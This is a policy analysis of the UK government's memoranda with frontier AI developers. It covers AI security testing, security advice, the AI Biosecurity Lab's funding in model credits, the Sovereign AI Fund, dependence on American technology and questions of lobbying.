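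AISI offers some expertise that is hard for a company to hire. Testers need secret government knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent. Governments also keep secret what they know about which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal AI models, and how. But the US government knows at least as much about both subjects, so Britain is a useful second source for an American developer.

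Public data is more sensitive to offer. In 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The memoranda are much more cautious, and Google DeepMind's doesn't allow personal data to be shared without a separate agreement. The government could give the companies public data, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet.

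The state is also a large customer. A government review in January 2025 put the public sector's spending on digital technology at about £26 billion a year. AI companies would compete for that money even without a memorandum, and those that have signed one must still compete for it.

A memorandum with the UK may help a company more abroad than in Britain. Hassabis and colleagues described Google DeepMind's partnership with the UK as "a blueprint for other countries", and Anthropic's later memorandum with Australia resembles its British one. A company can tell a cautious ministry in another country that it already works with the country that has the best-known AI testing institute. This costs the Treasury nothing, but a minister who has been photographed with a chief executive may find it awkward to criticise the company later.

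### Security advice for AI developers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations protect their computer networks. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, helps them protect their buildings and guard against threats from people, including employees who steal secrets and investors acting for a foreign state. An AI developer needs both kinds of help, because a thief could get its model weights by hacking the company or by recruiting someone who works there.

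In an open letter to business leaders, UK ministers described the NCSC's advice and training as free and intended for organisations of every size. The NCSC also runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on their networks.

Its advice on AI is also public. In November 2023, the agency introduced guidelines for building AI systems securely, backed by partner agencies in countries including Norway and Nigeria (Claire W, 2023). There is also a voluntary code of practice, and the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the agency's AI work as covering all AI systems, with a particular focus on the organisations that develop and deploy them. The NPSA and the NCSC jointly publish Secure Innovation, guidance for technology start-ups on topics such as checking investors and travelling abroad with sensitive information.

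A research programme announced in January 2026 comes closer to what a frontier company needs. In the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), DSIT, AISI and the NCSC said they would work together on protecting model weights. They were interested in hardware that protects a model while it is running, ways to prove that a computer is running exactly the weights its owner approved, and better ways to detect someone moving weights out of a data centre.

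The three bodies invited model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and universities to send up to five pages each, and did not ask for a memorandum. They wanted to know which attacks companies feared most and where existing defences fell short. At that stage the government was learning from industry at least as much as advising it.

Both agencies also advise some organisations privately and may well do this for frontier companies, though neither side would have much reason to announce it. The help is probably most useful to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their training in the US and would naturally turn to American agencies, though their London staff may also have sensitive information to protect. If British intelligence learned that a hostile state was about to steal a model, it would presumably warn the developer whether or not the company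 had signed a memorandum with DSIT. Security advice is therefore a real benefit of working in Britain, but it doesn't explain why companies signed memoranda.

### What the companies give

Early access to models is the companies' most valuable contribution, because a government can't get it anywhere else. Providing it takes a developer some engineering time and carries some risk, since testers might leak details or find something that delays a release. In return, specialists examine the company's model for free.

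Usage data is easier for a company to give. Anthropic's memorandum mentions using its data on what people do with AI, which could show officials which jobs are changing before employment statistics do. The Treasury evidently wants this kind of knowledge, since it set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape work (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). But Anthropic sees only its own users, and it chooses what to report. Three days before Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum, Anthropic also began publishing much of this research openly.

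The government also gains from using the models. By October 2026, two pilots of frontier AI in government cyber defence had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. In its announcement, the department didn't say how many were serious or credit a memorandum.

Google DeepMind's best example is Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents into digital data. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that it does in 40 seconds what takes a person up to two hours. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because a planner still has to check the result before relying on it. A government team built Extract with Gemini, and ministers announced it six months before the Google DeepMind memorandum.

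Staff and offices are harder to count as gifts. Anthropic's engineers saved the government money by working on the GOV.UK assistant, at least for the first year. But companies open London offices mainly to hire the people who live there. The country gains jobs and tax revenue, while its start-ups and universities lose some of those people to the companies.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest exchange so far, the AI Biosecurity Lab, came in October 2026, and no memorandum provided for it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, which the government had not yet named.

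The government advertised "up to £300mn" of backing, which adds together quite different things.

| Contributor | Contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public money |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | Research collaboration; it "will look to provide" access to models |
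| Basecamp Research, a British company | No figure | Access to its biology models, and expertise |

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the companies' contribution was not cash. She also found no director, site or start date in the announcement, and no period over which the government would spend its £100 million.

A model credit lets the laboratory use the company's models without charge, up to a set value at the company's own prices. The cost to the company is what it spends on serving the laboratory. Real margins aren't public, but if a company spent 50p on computing for every £1 of use it sold, £100 million in credits would cost it £50 million if the laboratory used them all, and £10 million if it used a fifth. When computing power is scarce, the company gives up close to the full price of the credits used, because it could have sold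 the same capacity to somebody else.

The laboratory may struggle to use so many credits. If it employed 100 researchers, the £200 million in credits would come to £2 million per researcher. Large teams of AI agents could use that much, but biology also needs people, equipment and experiments, which credits don't pay for. The public £100 million will probably have to cover most of those costs. The laboratory may therefore leave some of the companies' gift unused if it can't hire scientists and run experiments fast enough.

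Credits also tie users to the donor, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's can't be spent on each other's models. Researchers will build software and working habits around whichever models are free. When the credits run out, the laboratory will have to pay full price or spend time switching to something else. Having two donors helps, because the laboratory can compare their models and keep both in use. It could also protect itself by storing its data and methods in forms that work with any model, and by asking now what the models will cost afterwards.

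Special access probably matters more than the credits. Companies block many biology questions in their public models because the answers could help someone make a weapon, but a biosecurity laboratory has to ask those questions. If a donor withdraws this access, the laboratory can't simply buy it. Since September 2026, British officials have known that someone other than the donor might make the decision to withdraw it.

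In return, the companies get demanding expert users, an early view of where their models fail at biology, and public recognition for reducing a danger that their products may increase. Britain still benefits, because even if the laboratory used only a quarter of the credits, it would get £50 million of computing that the government would otherwise have to buy or go without. But ministers should not treat £1 of credit as worth £1 of public money.

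Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed a memorandum to make the offer, and Basecamp Research doesn't appear to have one. NVIDIA, whose memorandum with DSIT is about telecoms, made a similar gift that month, pledging $250 million of computing power for British AI safety research.

### Influence for a middle-sized country

Ministers say Britain has little chance of matching American or Chinese spending on AI, but can still influence how companies develop it because Britain understands the technology and has people's trust. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with both countries as they build more powerful systems.

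The best evidence for this came at the end of November 2026, when Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on a Saturday and asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Two days later he set out his guardrails for AI, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and invited the companies to use AISI for independent evaluations. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) added that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Few leaders of countries Britain's size could reach both men in a weekend and also had an institute able to check their claims.

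However, access to a company does not guarantee influence over what it does. AISI has persuaded developers to repair safeguards, which is real influence over a narrow matter. No company is publicly known to have cancelled or substantially delayed a model because the British government asked it to. In October Narayan rightly told developers that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks, but he had no power to make them comply.

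Setting standards may be Britain's best way to gain more influence. If other governments adopted AISI's tests, a company would have to take them seriously in every large market, whatever it thought of Britain. Adoption depends on countries agreeing in 2027, and the US can block agreement in the G20, which works by consensus.

### Dependence and the Sovereign AI Fund

Critics of dependence can quote the AI minister, Narayan, who said when the Treasury announced its October package, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." In the same press release, the Treasury promised to cut the country's dependence on others and welcomed up to £200 million of credits from two American companies.

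Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June had already shown the danger of depending on American technology. Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies and had to improve funding for start-ups and build more of the "tech stack" itself, from chips to applications. The American government openly wants the opposite. The export clause in the two countries' 2025 technology memorandum covers the "full stack". It formally applies to British exports too, but Britain has no full stack to sell.

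The government says it wants sovereign capability, but it has had trouble defining the term. Onwurah's committee asked Kendall for a definition, an assessment of how much the country had and a way to measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that sovereign capability meant the country having "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", including domestic infrastructure and companies able to compete. She then listed spending but gave no assessment or measure, so her letter doesn't show whether the country has become less dependent.

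A more useful definition would start with what has to keep working if a supplier or foreign government withdraws. A hospital might need a second model it can switch to within a day, and AISI might need enough computing power and skilled staff to test any model it can obtain, neither of which requires a British rival to OpenAI.

The government has put money into British firms. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reported that the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund opened on 16 April. Besides investment, companies can get time on public supercomputers, visa decisions within a working day and help selling to government. DSIT also proposed £96 million of research contracts, worth up to £5 million each, under which the companies would keep their inventions.

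The Treasury added £60 million to the fund in October. Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, put the June hardware plan at £1.1 billion, though its supercomputer will not arrive until 2030. In August, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) offered start-ups a way into the public sector.

These sums can help a start-up a great deal but are too small to fund a frontier developer. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offered a single laboratory total more than a third of the £560 million fund.

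The fund's first three investments also show how hard it is to separate British AI from the companies Britain depends on. Callosum makes software that lets different kinds of chip work together, which could help avoid reliance on one chip maker. The other two companies grew out of Google DeepMind. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, and David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which is working on new ways for AI to learn. The fund's panel of "AI Ambassadors" includes Raia Hadsell, a Google DeepMind researcher. There is no sign that she influenced either investment, but a fund meant to reduce dependence on foreign companies should say how it handles such connections.

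Those same investments are a good reply to the critics. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it in London, and some of the people it trained there now run companies that the government wants to support, so dependence on a foreign owner has produced domestic skill. Almost every country also depends on foreign chips and models, and refusing American AI would leave British hospitals and businesses with worse tools.

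Both points are fair reasons to use foreign AI, but they don't justify relying on it without an alternative. The dependence account has the best evidence of the three, because the US government has already interrupted supply twice in one year. The memoranda didn't create this dependence, but they contain nothing to reduce it.

### Lobbying, regulation and public opinion

On the least flattering account, companies use partnership to get close to ministers and soften the rules. The timing lends this some support. On 11 February 2025 the British government joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and two days later Kyle and Amodei signed the first memorandum. Ministers did not introduce the law on powerful models they had planned in 2024, and for more than a year they favoured AI developers over musicians on copyright.

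The companies had access to ministers. Using published government records, the Guardian counted about 28 meetings between Kyle and people from the technology sector in six months, far more than his predecessor held. It also reported that he and Altman had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a possible cost of £2 billion. The idea did not go ahead, and Kyle reportedly never took it very seriously.

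Former politicians have moved to the companies as well. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. George Osborne, a former chancellor, took a job running OpenAI for Countries. Both are Conservatives, which presumably limits their influence with Labour ministers, but they know how Whitehall works and whom to call. Clifford's role at Anthropic raises a greater concern, because he wrote the government's AI plan.

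Ministers sometimes openly offer companies influence over the rules. The Sovereign AI Fund promises companies the chance to shape regulation, along with money and visas. Consulting start-ups is sensible, because they know things about bad rules that officials don't, but the government presented this access as a benefit of receiving its investment rather than as a consultation open to everyone.

The public would like firmer rules. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, and TIME reported that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. The question about proof of safety was easy to agree with because it didn't mention delay or cost. Support for rules was similar but milder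 when the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people in late 2024 what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulation. These results don't concern the memoranda or prove that lobbying caused the gap between ministers and the public.

Several of the companies' wishes also went unmet. In March 2026, ministers backed away from copyright changes the companies wanted. In October they moved towards new powers over AI, even though they accepted up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Fear of annoying Washington, or of losing access to new models, explains the lack of an AI law at least as well as company lobbying does, and Reynolds himself cited the fear of losing access.

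Still, nobody outside government can rule lobbying out. Departments publish the date of each ministerial meeting and a few words about it, such as "to discuss AI", but no minutes, and they don't usually list officials' meetings. The register of lobbyists, set up by a 2014 law, covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff. The policy teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore lobby the government regularly without registering.
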